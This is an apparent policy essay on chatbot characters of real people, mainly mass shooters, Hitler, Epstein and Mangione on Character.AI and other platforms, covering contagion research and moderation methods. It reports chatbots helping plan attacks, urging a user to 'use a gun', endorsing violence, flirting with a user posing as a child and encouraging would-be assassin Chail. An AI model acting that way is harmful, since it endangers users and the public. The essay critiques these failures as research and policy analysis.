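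The characters Reuters tested are poor examples of satire or fan fiction. A Taylor Swift character's offer to meet on her tour bus makes no joke about her. Fan fiction is harmless because writer and reader both know it is invented, and a character that claims to be the real singer removes that shared knowledge. This is a reason to regulate what characters do, without restricting political satire or the argument about the album.

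### Narrower rules

Whenever a user asks whether a celebrity character is the actual person, the model should step out of the role and say it is not. This briefly interrupts the fiction, which seems a minor drawback. Staff can easily test this by asking each popular celebrity character the question in several wordings. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* similarly bars impersonating anyone, living or dead, without explicit disclosure.

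A rule of **no sexual content** about real people would prohibit plenty of erotic fan fiction and the Falwell advertisement, so it is easier to defend as a platform's own rule than as a law. The platform would be declining to have its model write sexual scenes about a named person on demand, and people could still write their own. To close the gap that Vanniall found, the rule has to apply whenever users would recognise the person, whatever name the character's profile uses.

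The **no minors** rule has to cover both the people portrayed and the users. Scobell's age should have ruled out a public character of him, even a polite one, on a service that generates pictures. A platform that cannot keep romance and drugs out of chats with 14-year-olds should not offer them free-form chat with celebrity characters.

Requiring **licences only for voices and photorealistic likenesses** would leave text and cartoons open to everyone. Realistic voices and photographs do the most to make a fake convincing, and they add little to a joke that works in text. OpenAI's *Usage policies* similarly restrict the use of a person's photorealistic image or voice without consent. Laws on digital replicas also focus on voice and appearance.

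A licence does not guarantee control, however. Meta had paid to use the voice of the wrestler and actor John Cena, but the Wall Street Journal found in 2025 that a chatbot with his voice would hold sexual conversations with a user posing as a 14-year-old. Fortune (2023) found milder failures when it tried the characters Meta had made with celebrities. The one played by the quarterback Tom Brady seemed to have no information about his snack brand and recommended pizza and wings. The talent agency CAA wants performers to be able to set restrictions on how others use their likeness and monitor that use. A chatbot contract would need to provide for both, and give performers the right to have the character switched off.

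## Chatbots of mass shooters on Character.AI and similar sites

Reporters found characters of school shooters on Character.AI in October 2024 and still found them there in March 2026. The main problem with these characters is that they glorify the killers, whose own consent hardly matters. Adam Lanza murdered 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in 2012 and shot himself the same morning. The families of those he killed have the most reason to object to a character of him.

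### Killers as friends and boyfriends

Futurism's *A Google-Backed AI Startup Is Hosting Chatbots Modeled After Real-Life School Shooters* (2024) reports that a Character.AI account registered to a 14-year-old gave access that December to dozens of characters of killers and of the children they had killed, as well as to scenarios that put the user inside a school during an attack.

One creator had published more than 20 characters, nearly all of them young murderers. Several were of Lanza, and the most popular had over 27,000 chats. One had him playing Dance Dance Revolution in an arcade, and another made the user his babysitter. The creator described Elliot Rodger as "the perfect gentleman", a phrase that echoes his manifesto. Rodger killed six people in California in 2014 in a plot to punish women. The creator's profile said the characters were "for educational and historical purposes".

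Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, who killed 12 students and a teacher at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, had especially keen fans. One Harris character offered "empathetic support for mental health struggles", including anger management. A Klebold character was a gentle boyfriend who liked shooting games and cuddling. Character.AI's homepage recommended another Harris character, which had more than 157,400 chats, to the 14-year-old's account. The character's description named the massacre and the two guns Harris carried. When the reporter typed "I want to kill my classmates" into a chat, the site did not intervene.

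The characters of victims impersonated real people, as Jennifer Crecente's did. Many used a child's full name and photograph. The youngest child was six, and the character of that child had nearly 16,000 chats. Some victims appeared as ghosts or angels and told users where they had died, while others were the user's pupil, child or love interest. Scenarios often had vague titles such as "Texas School" but listed real victims' names once the chat began.

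A ban on praising killers would not cover most of the victim characters, so platforms need a separate rule for them. YouTube has such a rule in Google's *Harassment & cyberbullying policies*, which forbid realistic simulations in which dead children or victims of well-known violent events describe how they died. In 2024 Character.AI had no such rule, only a general ban on impersonation.

### The company's statement and the email

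Futurism sent Character.AI a few examples, including three of the five Lanza characters by the same creator. The company deleted those three but left the other two and the creator's account online. It did not reply to Futurism but gave Forbes a statement, printed in *Character.AI Faces Scrutiny Over School Shooter Chatbots* (2025). The company said that the creators had violated its terms of service and that "the Characters have been removed from the platform". It said it used industry-standard blocklists and its own, which it regularly expanded. It also promised to filter the characters that minors could see and to reduce minors' access to topics such as crime and violence.

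Weeks after the investigation, the email address for the 14-year-old's account received an email with the subject line "Vladislav Ribnikar sent you a message". Vladislav Ribnikar is a primary school in Belgrade where a 13-year-old pupil killed nine children and a security guard in 2023. Harrison Dupré writes in *Character.AI Says It's Made Huge Changes to Protect Underage Users* that the link in the email opened a scenario that placed the user in the eighth grade at the school. The listed classmates had the first names of the killer and of eight girls he had shot.

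The software probably selected this character because the reporters had briefly tried it during the first investigation. Platforms commonly send such messages to bring people back to an unfinished chat. Character.AI could less plausibly claim not to have noticed this character than most of its millions of others, because it had hundreds of thousands of chats and the company's own system was advertising it to a child. Character.AI took it down soon after Harrison Dupré asked about it. The creator's other characters based on the Belgrade shooting stayed up.

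### The search in March 2026

Fifteen months after its first investigation, Futurism searched the site again for killers' names. It found characters of Lanza, Rodger, Harris and Klebold, and of several less famous school shooters such as Kip Kinkel and Barry Loukaitis. One account had 24 characters of real mass killers, each with the killer's name and picture. The creator described Klebold as "full of love" and Loukaitis as "caring, sweet and violent". CNN, testing chatbots at the same time, found a character of Salvador Ramos, who attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas, with a mirror selfie he had taken as its picture.

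At least one of these characters was made after 2024. Futurism also found a character of Rickard Andersson, who attacked an adult education centre in Sweden in February 2025, so someone must have made it after Character.AI told Forbes that it was expanding its blocklists. By the time Futurism found these characters, Character.AI had made one improvement, barring under-18s from open-ended chat. If its age checks worked, the people talking to these characters were adults.

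The characters already broke Character.AI's written rules. In 2024 the terms of use banned impersonation, "excessively violent" content and anything "promoting terrorism or violent extremism". The bans on violence and extremism clearly cover a game set during the Uvalde shooting, but a Klebold character who acts as an affectionate boyfriend does not, on its face, depict violence or promote terrorism. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content* quotes a broader version of the company's guidelines, from May 2026, that bans "any promotion or depiction of real-world violence", so a school-shooting scenario breaks the rule even if it condemns the gunman. The boyfriend character still depicts no violence, so the clearest rule against it is the ban on impersonation, which Character.AI had never enforced consistently.

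### What Graphika counted

Graphika found no more than 50 hateful or violent extremist characters on any of the five platforms it searched. Mass shooters were only some of these, as the totals also included a Nazi version of Taylor Swift, cartoon figures of the Third Reich and racist caricatures. By comparison, Graphika found over 10,000 characters that sexualised minors. The extremist totals suggest a small problem, but they cover only characters that were live on 31 January 2025 and that appeared in searches for a sample of related keywords.

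Most of the shooter characters seemed to be made for erotic roleplay, with the killings as backstory. They included versions of Nikolas Cruz, who attacked a high school in Parkland, Florida, and Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black worshippers in a Charleston church. Graphika judged the characters' purpose from clues such as the tags their creators chose. It gave no count, so "most" is an informed impression.

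Graphika's figure is best treated as a minimum, since other searches found more characters. In October 2024, *Chatbot service Character.ai takes down school shooting, ‘Diddy party’ simulators*, from the San Francisco news site Gazetteer SF, counted at least 16 characters of Lanza and 20 of Ramos on Character.AI alone. The company deleted some characters between that count and Graphika's, which may explain part of the difference. But a keyword search also misses a lot. It would have to include the name of a Serbian primary school to find the Belgrade scenario and the word "Texas" to find the one set in Uvalde, and it can't find private characters at all.

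The number of characters is also a poor measure of how much people use them, since one Harris character could attract more chats than dozens of obscure ones. Chat counts are hard to interpret too. Futurism reported that the creator of the Lanza characters had personally logged 244,500 chats, which suggests that the site counts something closer to messages than to conversations. If so, a few devoted fans could produce a large total. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, estimates that thousands of people have talked to characters of murderers, serial killers and school shooters.

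The low number weakens the argument that users create too many characters for staff to read. Graphika's upper limit of 50 per platform puts the total at no more than 250 characters across all five. Even if Graphika found only one in ten, a few moderators could read the descriptions of all 2,500 in about a week. There are also few famous mass killers compared with private people, and reporters found the characters using only a search box.

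### The true crime community

The "true crime community", or TCC, is an online fandom fascinated by mass killers, especially school shooters. Few of the millions of people who follow true crime podcasts and documentaries have anything to do with it. The fandom grew largely out of the "Columbiners", fans of Harris and Klebold, according to *True Crime Community* (2026) by the US research organisation CNA. Wisconsin's public radio network, WPR, describes Columbiners as groupies who see the two as heroes and romanticise them.

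The fandom had networks on Tumblr and X before people could make chatbots, and Graphika sees the characters as one more way for members to explore a shared interest. Fans who once wrote stories about Klebold can now talk to a chatbot of him. Graphika found one creator who described their page as "TCC for everyone" and offered characters of shooters and serial killers with sexually suggestive tags. Some creators have no link to the fandom, and Graphika attributes characters that only repeat extremist ideology to individuals acting alone.

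*The True Crime Community (TCC)*, a guide from ADL, a US group that monitors antisemitism and extremism, says that most followers of the true crime community are minors or young adults. They range from fans to people who venerate killers and, in extreme cases, imitate them. Many also come for belonging and status. Most never commit violence. *How the True Crime Community Generates Its Own Killers*, from ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, links the community to at least nine attacks and 16 foiled plots between January 2024 and April 2026. *True Crime Community*, a study from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, counts 21 attacks and plots in 2024 and 2025. The totals differ partly because the community is a loose fandom with no membership list, so researchers have to judge who belonged to it. Neither total shows that chatbots played a part in the violence or plots.

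### Glorification without a call to violence

The boyfriend version of Klebold glorifies him because he is famous only for the massacre. Anyone who wants a gentle boyfriend who plays shooting games can invent one, and giving him Klebold's name and face makes the murder of 13 people part of his appeal. Urging users to attack a school would break almost any platform's rules, but this character doesn't do that, and a check for violent language would find little wrong with it.

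Rodger's case is more direct, because he killed people over his belief that women had wronged him by not desiring him. A character that presents him as a perfect gentleman for users to adore repeats his own view of himself, in which the women were at fault. Sympathetic portrayals can have a similar effect. A Harris character that helps users with depression presents him as a fellow sufferer and leaves out the students he shot.

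But a writer can sympathize with a killer without glorifying him. Klebold's mother wrote a memoir about loving a son who had done something monstrous, and a good novel can show how a lonely boy comes to murder his classmates. Those books keep readers aware of the victims. Some teenagers may talk to a Klebold character because they feel bullied, not because they admire what he did. That is a reason to be lenient with them, but it hardly justifies keeping the character.

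Moderators could ask whether a character would work just as well under an invented name. If it would, the real name adds little except the thrill of the crime. Lanza's babysitter scenario, for example, would work equally well as a story about a fictional boy, whereas a character that explains how people failed to act on warning signs about Lanza has to refer to him. Moderators would also have to ask whether the character praises the killer, because one that recites his manifesto with approval needs his real name too.

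### Luigi Mangione before a trial

More than a dozen characters of Luigi Mangione appeared on Character.AI within days of his arrest in December 2024 over the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson. The three most popular had over 10,000 chats before the company disabled them on 12 December, according to Landymore's *People Are Making AI Versions of Luigi Mangione*. Forbes asked one of the remaining characters whether to use violence against other health insurance executives, and it replied, "We should, but not yet." Another said violence was morally wrong. Character.AI told Forbes it had put Mangione on a blocklist. It disabled the character that had endorsed violence but left the other online.

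That distinction makes sense if the only concern is incitement. But the peaceful character still spoke for a real man without his consent, about a murder he was only accused of and later pleaded not guilty to. The first character talked as though he were guilty and planning more. An accused person has good reason to object to both, particularly before a jury has heard the evidence.

A ban on characters of killers would work better if it applied once the authorities had publicly named someone as a suspect, not only after a conviction. Lanza, Harris, Klebold and Rodger all died before anyone could try them, so a ban that required a conviction would allow the characters that the fandom likes best. It would also not cover the weeks after an attack, when interest is greatest. Banning characters of suspects would protect anyone who turns out to be innocent from a chatbot that plays them as a murderer.

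A platform can ban chatbots that play Mangione without banning mention of him. This addresses the objection that people should be free to discuss him because he became a symbol in an argument about American health insurance. Users could still discuss him on the same platform with a fictional insurance executive, or a fictional patient whose insurer refused a claim.

### Adolf Hitler in a history lesson

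Graphika found six characters of Hitler on the five platforms. Unlike the characters of shooters, they mostly imitated his way of speaking and his ideology. Character.AI seemed to block his name in October 2024, though Gazetteer SF found a character called "Adolf_Hitler1488" (1488 is a neo-Nazi code). The site filtered out almost all of its replies.

Hitler is the strongest case for an educational exception. Pupils study his speeches, and actors play him in serious films. A class could ask a Hitler chatbot why Germans voted for him, and the exercise would be pointless if the character had an invented name. But a chatbot that leaves out his antisemitism would show pupils a milder Hitler than the real one, while one that plays him faithfully would write new Nazi propaganda and adapt it to each pupil's objections. A teacher could correct either version in class, but people usually use companion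 platforms alone.

A historian character who quotes Hitler and explains the quotations would teach nearly as much and avoid both problems. Teachers who want students to role-play with Hitler could use a private character on a service built for schools. Public companion platforms can reasonably do without a Hitler character, especially since the creator of the Lanza characters also claimed an educational purpose.

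### Jeffrey Epstein as a best friend

A rule about mass murder or terrorism would not cover Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for trafficking girls. In October 2025, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *A Jeffrey Epstein chatbot flirting with children* described a Character.AI character called "Bestie Epstein". When an adult reporter told it that she was a child, it kept flirting, asked for her secrets and mentioned the "wild tales tucked away in that pretty head". *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the character had logged more than 3,000 conversations.

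The character's behaviour towards the user was close to what the real man did to his victims. The character's name made this worse, but an invented "bestie" who flirted with a child would also be unacceptable. A platform therefore needs a rule against sexual behaviour towards children that applies to every character, and a rule about perpetrators that includes sexual abusers.

Character.AI removed an Epstein character after an inquiry from Gazetteer SF in 2024, and it removed "Bestie Epstein" after one from the Bureau. By March 2026 the site again had Epstein scenarios, including an "Epstein Island Adventure" that featured Donald Trump and Bill Clinton, according to Gadget Review's *Character.AI Hosts Jeffrey Epstein Island Roleplay RPG Scenarios*. Users with youth accounts could not chat with them but could read the descriptions and generate images. Satire of Epstein's powerful friends is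 worth protecting, but it does not require a game set on the island where he abused girls.

### What other platforms forbid

JanitorAI has the most detailed rule on killers. It bans true crime, including any retelling in which people can still identify the real case, even if the names are changed. That would cover "Texas School". It allows fictional murder, kidnapping and stalking. JanitorAI immediately closes the account of anyone who supports or recruits for real extremists, whereas Character.AI left the Lanza creator's account open.

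An earlier version of JanitorAI's rule barred content that "advocates for" perpetrators such as Hitler, Pol Pot or Stalin. The June 2026 version bans all real dictators, but the same page expressly permits Julius Caesar, who held the title of dictator, and Genghis Khan, who killed far more people than any school shooter. The company explains that wars before 1914 are distant enough to do less harm. That is sensible, because Genghis Khan's victims have no living parents who could be distressed by a character of him.

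Meta's rules for AI Studio also prohibit characters of terrorists and mass murderers, Futurism reported in January 2025, but NBC News found Hitler characters on the platform. Cantina's rules on using bots don't specifically list killers as prohibited, but Cantina forbids users to engage with bots in ways that promote violence.

JanitorAI's approach suits public companion platforms best. It forbids the sober criminology character along with the romantic one, but this is a small loss because a student can ask an ordinary chatbot about Lanza without it pretending to be him. Otherwise, moderators would have to judge the tone of every killer character, and a creator can easily write a sober description and then steer the chats towards romance. Graphika also found violent extremists on JanitorAI in January 2025, before the rule had its current wording, so even a strict rule depends on someone searching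 for the names it forbids.

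## Whether talking to a killer character encourages violence

People who want killer characters banned often argue that the characters could lead to another shooting. They could mean that befriending an admiring version of Eric Harris or Adam Lanza makes the average user more likely to hurt someone, or that the chats don't affect most users but raise the risk for a few who already think about violence. The second claim could be true even if every study of ordinary users found no effect.

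Both claims are true only if the attacker would have been less dangerous without the character. This is hard to show, because someone who chats with a Harris character for months usually sought it out, and may have admired Harris long before the first message.

Peter Langman, a psychologist who studies school shooters, told Futurism that violent films and games are not widely believed to be a root cause of mass murder. But he thought a chatbot's encouragement, or even its indifference, could seem like permission to someone already on the way to violence. "It's not going to cause them to do it," he said, but "it may lower the threshold". He also worried that hours with a chatbot would keep a troubled teenager away from friends, sports and dates.

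### The CCDH and CNN test

A test often cited in this debate, published in March 2026, measured whether chatbots help users plan violence, not whether talking to a killer character encourages it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys on ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Replika and Character.AI. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that they ran 18 scenarios in November and December 2025, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that the prompts contained clues to the user's motives, such as racist remarks or the vocabulary of incels, an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them. The user's questions about weapons or places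 therefore came with warning signs.

On average, the chatbots gave usable help in about 75 per cent of responses and discouraged violence in 12 per cent. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97 per cent of the time, while Claude discouraged the user in 76 per cent of responses. Kaun (2026) writes in slides for CCDH that the chatbots told users where to buy weapons and which ones suit a mass attack, and gave them maps of schools and political offices.

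Character.AI gave help in 83.3 per cent of CNN's tests, according to Futurism, and several other chatbots gave help more often. CCDH called Character.AI "uniquely unsafe" because it actively encouraged violence in seven cases. Character.AI suggested that one user assault a politician he disliked, and told another to "use a gun" on a health insurance company's chief executive. After giving a user the address of a political party's headquarters, it asked whether he was planning "a little raid".

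Meta said it had acted to fix the problem the test had found. Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the test. The results may therefore no longer hold, but the companies did not dispute in those replies what the chatbots wrote in 2025. Gizmodo thought the findings looked limited in scope and statistical rigour. That is fair, because 18 scenarios written to probe for failures cannot show how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. Some of the help, such as a campus map, is easy to find elsewhere.

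For killer characters, the main limitation is that no real teenagers took part. The researchers measured whether a chatbot would help or encourage someone who already seemed to want to attack, not whether talking to a Lanza character makes anyone want to attack.

Later tests have also focused more on the chatbots than on their users. ISD's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) examines whether chatbots interrupt or intensify the conversation when someone raises antisemitic, misogynist or anti-migrant ideas. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes a benchmark that tested how 11 chatbots handle a user with a grievance. The benchmark comes from the Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand.

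### Imitation after mass shootings

In *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (2015), Sherry Towers and colleagues fitted US records to a model in which each attack briefly raises the chance of another. They estimated that the raised risk lasted 13 days on average, and that each mass killing with guns led to at least 0.30 more and each school shooting to at least 0.22 more. They found no such effect for shootings with fewer deaths. They suggested that these were too common to make national news, although they had not measured news coverage.

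Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek studied mass killings between 2006 and 2013 and concluded in 2018 that the clusters could have arisen by chance. James Alan Fox and colleagues, who did measure news coverage, found in 2021 that mass public shootings produced a great deal of news, but that the news had little effect on the number of shootings in the short term.

Michael Jetter and Jay Walker reached the opposite conclusion in a 2018 working paper. They used natural disasters, which push shootings off the evening news for unrelated reasons, to isolate the effect of coverage. They estimated that an average amount of coverage caused about three more mass shootings in the following week, more than half of all those in their sample. That effect is implausibly large because they counted several mass shootings a week, and many shootings on such broad lists grow out of local disputes between people who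 have little reason to copy a stranger on television.

Studies of timing would also miss most of the imitation that matters here, because Columbine's admirers have carried out attacks many years after it. The evidence from individual cases is stronger, since attackers often name the killers they admire. David Riedman, who created a database of US school shootings, links seven recent ones to the true crime community. His *Algorithmic extremism with AI-powered radicalization tools* puts their toll at 11 dead and 53 injured over two years. A 15-year-old girl carried out one of them in Madison, Wisconsin, in December 2024. A Tennessee teenager she followed on X called her a hero online, then shot a student at his own school a month later.

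These cases show that some attackers copy others, but not how much the fandom raises the risk of violence. Some of the attackers might have become violent without it and copied someone else.

### The case for not naming killers

Tom and Caren Teves founded the campaign No Notoriety after a gunman murdered their son Alex in a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, in 2012. The campaign asks news organisations to limit their use of killers' names and pictures, because some killers seek fame and study the fame of earlier killers. Withholding the name removes part of the reward and makes it harder for the next attacker to identify with the killer. The public loses little, because reporters can still describe the attack and the warning signs.

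Although Lankford has doubts about contagion, he and Eric Madfis proposed in 2018 that the media leave out killers' names and faces and report everything else. The two positions are compatible because a teenager can be drawn to a killer's fame years after the attack, which would not produce clusters of attacks within two weeks. Critics reply that names spread online anyway and that the public sometimes needs them. Nobody has shown that leaving out the name prevents attacks.

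A killer character supplies what the campaign wants to withhold and also presents the killer as lovable. If fame is the attraction, the harm does not require a long conversation. A boy who wants people to remember him only has to see that strangers still want Dylan Klebold as a boyfriend 27 years after Columbine. This is a reason to remove killer characters from public listings and recommendations even if the chats turn out to be harmless.

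### Violent video games and ordinary users

Video game research is the closest thing to evidence on the average user. Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull (2018) combined 24 studies of more than 17,000 young people. Those who played violent games became slightly more physically aggressive over time, but after the researchers allowed for other influences, gaming explained less than 1 per cent of the differences in aggression. Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein (2019) surveyed about 1,000 British teenagers on the games they played and their carers on how the teenagers behaved, and found no link between violent games and aggressive behaviour.

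In an experiment by Simone Kühn and colleagues, adults who played Grand Theft Auto V daily for two months became no more aggressive than people who played The Sims 3 or no game. In 2020 the American Psychological Association accepted a small link between violent games and behaviour such as yelling and pushing, but said there was too little evidence to blame games for violence.

It would therefore be surprising if an affectionate Klebold character made the average fan violent, when weeks of playing shooting games have so little effect. But the comparison is imperfect, because most games do not involve loving a real murderer, and a game cannot respond when a player confides that he hates his classmates. The narrower claim also concerns an effect on roughly one person in a million, which none of these studies could have detected.

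### Kye Allen on rare cases

Kye Allen, a researcher on extremism, rejects the broad claim but accepts a version of the narrow one. In *You Talkin’ to Me?* (2025), he sees no "generalisable, straight line" from chatbots of killers to violence. He thinks many users are curious, or belong to the same tradition of dark fandom as the women who wrote heartfelt letters to the serial killer Ted Bundy.

Allen points out that even popular works of art have contributed to violence by a few unstable people. John Hinckley became obsessed with *Taxi Driver* and shot President Reagan to impress one of its actors, Jodie Foster. Mark Chapman, who murdered John Lennon, identified with the narrator of *The Catcher in the Rye*. Unlike a film, a chatbot adapts to each user, may remember earlier conversations and tends to agree. A user with delusions may take that agreement as confirmation. Allen concludes that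 radicalisation by chatbot is exceedingly rare but far more likely than someone harming another person because of *Taxi Driver*.

He gives no figures for either risk, but his judgement is reasonable, because Hinckley had to imagine Foster's interest in him, while a chatbot would have expressed it. But the argument applies to any agreeable chatbot, since an invented girlfriend can flatter a lonely man as well as a Harris character can. Giving the character a killer's name also offers an angry boy an example of what he might do and suggests that people will love him for it.

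Hinckley's reaction would be a poor reason to ban *Taxi Driver*, and American law makes it hard to restrict violent stories for that kind of reason. A company deciding which characters its own model will play can act on weaker evidence than a ban would require, because users lose very little when a character is unavailable and a single school shooting would be a catastrophe.

### Attackers who used chatbots

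There appears to be no public record of a named attacker who talked to a perpetrator character. The closest is a claim by Matt Kriner, head of the Institute for Countering Digital Extremism, who says, according to Allen, that would-be attackers have re-created the Columbine shooters as chatbots and communicated with them. Allen gives no names, dates or number of cases, and "would-be" leaves open how close these people came to an attack.

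Someone who builds a Harris chatbot presumably admires him already. If Kriner is right, dangerous people use such characters, but the characters may not have made them dangerous. The lack of named cases is weak evidence that the characters don't encourage violence, because the police rarely publish an attacker's chats and many killers have had no reason to mention them.

The documented cases involve other kinds of chatbot. Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) reports that he had exchanged about 5,000 messages with "Sarai", a companion on the app Replika. Chail believed that Sarai was an angel and that he was a Sith, a villain from *Star Wars*. When he told Sarai he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. This is the best example of a companion encouraging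 an attacker, but Sarai was an invented girlfriend, so a ban on killer characters would not have affected it.

On 10 February 2026, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home, then five pupils and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June for scenarios involving gun violence. Mother Jones (2026) reported that staff debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold of "credible and imminent" risk. The company only banned the account, and she opened another.

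In September the magazine published what it said were details of the chats. According to Dupré's *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (2026), they show her imagining mass murder with ChatGPT for months. Dupré also counted 37 lawsuits against OpenAI by affected families. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) reports that the magazine did not disclose its sources. OpenAI says it would refer such an account to the police under its revised rules. It is uncertain whether a referral would have stopped her, because doctors had already hospitalised her against her will, and the police had once confiscated guns from her home and later returned them.

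Other attackers also used ChatGPT. The man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 asked it how to operate his gun about three minutes before he started firing, Mother Jones reported. He had also discussed Columbine and other mass shootings with it, according to a lawsuit quoted in Riedman's *ChatGPT advised school shooter before rural Minnesota attack*. That comes closest to talking to a killer character, but asking a general-purpose chatbot about Columbine is different from befriending a chatbot that claims to be Harris. In Pirkkala, Finland, a 16-year-old used ChatGPT for months before stabbing three girls at his school in May 2025. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a think tank, reports at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025.

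Many of these attackers used the chatbot mainly to get information. Varga thinks that long conversations can also change what a user believes. He argues that each session starts where the last one ended, so ideas that once seemed extreme gradually come to seem normal, and the user thinks of them as his own. He acknowledges that the evidence consists mostly of case studies written after attacks. He has developed a product that monitors people's chats for such changes, which gives him a commercial interest in the problem.

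Together these cases make it plausible that a chatbot could help push a vulnerable person towards violence, but they give no reason to think a killer character is more dangerous than Sarai or ChatGPT.

### What study would settle the matter

An experiment to test whether talking to a killer character encourages violence would assign some people to chat with an admiring killer character and others to chat with something else, then count attacks. Running it with vulnerable teenagers would be unethical, and attacks by other people are too rare for it to be practical. If one user in a million commits an attack each year and the character doubles that risk, a study would need about 23 million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference within a year.

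A smaller experiment with healthy adults could test whether the characters change attitudes. Some would talk to a romantic Klebold character, some to an invented boyfriend with the same personality, and some to a historian who discusses Columbine. Researchers would ask everyone how much they sympathised with the killers and how much they remembered or cared about the victims, before the conversation, straight after it and a month later. If only the Klebold group became more sympathetic to him, the real name would be part of the cause. The experiment would provide good evidence about glorification but little about violence, since many people hold ugly opinions and never act on them.

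The most informative study would compare the chat records of attackers and people caught planning attacks with those of fans of the same age who spent as much time in the same online communities but never planned an attack. Researchers would check whether the attackers used killer characters more, and whether they began before or after they started planning. The narrow claim would be hard to dismiss if heavy use came before the planning and was much more common among attackers than among the other fans, but it would look weak if the attackers had used the characters no more than those fans did.

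Even this would leave some doubt, because two equally active fans can differ in ways their records do not show. Platforms could reduce that doubt by removing killer characters in stages, in random order. Researchers could then check whether users who lost access made fewer threats over the next few months than users who still had it. Threats are much more common than attacks, so the study could be far smaller than one that counted attacks. The platforms would have to share sensitive data, including some about children, with independent researchers under strict controls.

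### Distress to survivors

A platform does not have to wait for such a study before acting, because the characters can hurt people who never use them. A mother whose child Lanza shot at Sandy Hook may come across a page where a character of him plays an arcade game and strangers flirt with it. This would hurt her even if no user ever became violent. The evidence for this harm is mostly what bereaved relatives have said about characters of their own children, such as Drew Crecente's complaint to Character.AI. A loving portrait of the killer would likely hurt victims' families too.

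Survivors' distress alone is too broad a reason for restrictions, because documentaries and history books about Columbine also upset survivors, and the memoir by Klebold's mother probably did too. Survivors also disagree, and some want people to study the killers closely so that they can recognise the next one. But people can learn something about how the attack happened from these books and documentaries, which they can't from a chatbot that plays a killer as a boyfriend.

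The argument for protecting victims' families supports a different rule from the argument for preventing violence. Families mostly encounter public pages, search results and recommendations, so a rule to protect them would keep killers' names and faces out of those places. It would also cover characters of the murdered children, which are outside the scope of the research on imitation. Such a rule gives a platform little reason to read private chats. Preventing violence might require reading them, because a user who is planning an attack is more likely to reveal it there than on a character's public page.

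## Screening characters before and after publication

Character.AI introduced its main safeguards between October 2024 and November 2025. Some screen the characters that creators submit, and others limit who can talk to those characters.

Character.AI announced its first package of safety measures in October 2024, Anderson reported in *Character.AI Enhances Safety Measures with New Features for User Protection* (2024). The package included blocklists for user-made characters and the removal of characters whether or not a user had reported them, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. Users who typed certain words about suicide or self-harm would see a pop-up with helpline details.

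In late 2024 the company promised under-18s a separate model "with stricter guidelines", Futurism reported. ConductAtlas' *Under-18 Restricted AI Model* quotes the company's explanation that this model has more conservative classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as sexual or violent. Teenagers could also use only a narrower set of characters, while adults kept the full catalogue.

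On 29 October 2025, Character.AI said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit, according to Nolan. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, notes that teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with characters. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* explains that the company estimated users' ages from the type of character they chose to chat with. If its own tool and outside services could not settle someone's age, it might ask for a face scan or government ID, according to TechBriefly's *Character.AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025). The ban kept children out of long conversations with characters based on killers, but it did not help the families of the dead, who could still come across the characters' pages.

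The most detailed account of Character.AI's screening comes from its answers to a legal notice, which eSafety summarised in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. In September 2025 Character.AI had 37 safety staff, including 16 moderators. Chub AI and Nomi, a smaller companion app, had no dedicated safety staff. Character.AI said it ran classifiers on both users' messages and the model's replies, and blocklists on messages outside the under-18 service. eSafety did not test these claims, and it asked about child abuse, self-harm and pornography, not characters of real people.

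Outside researchers found that the checks on new characters were basic. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, confirmed that a keyword filter stopped creators from entering slurs and profanity, but they also found a character described as a "pedophile". They reported it, and it was still there several months later. The Verge's *The problem with custom AI chatbots* (2024) cites a Wired report that the company could take a week to investigate and remove a character.

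### Matching names and pictures

Name matching compares the text a creator enters with a list of forbidden names, and blocks any matching character or holds it for a person to check. It is fast and cheap, and the platform needs no personal data beyond the list. It misses everyone who isn't on the list and wrongly flags people who share a name with someone who is. "Adam Lanza" is rare enough to block outright, but a novelist might well call a detective Eric Harris. Requiring a second clue, such as the word "Columbine", would prevent most of these false matches. Even a plain list should have caught the killers' full names that Futurism found in March 2026.

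Creators can get round any of the methods described here by changing whatever it checks, so platforms need to combine several.

Picture matching can mean recognising a photograph or recognising a face. To recognise a photograph, software reduces it to a short code, called a hash, that stays nearly the same when someone resizes the image, and looks for that code in a database. Character.AI used one such tool, PhotoDNA, to find known child abuse images among uploads. A platform could do the same with the few press photographs of each mass shooter. Wrong matches are rare, and the software does not need to identify faces, but it will miss a different photograph of the same person.

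Face matching would catch a different photograph of the same person. The software turns measurements of the face in each upload into a numerical template and compares it with the templates of protected people. False matches increase with the number of people on the register. If the software matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, a register of 10,000 people gives each new face a 1 per cent chance of a false match.

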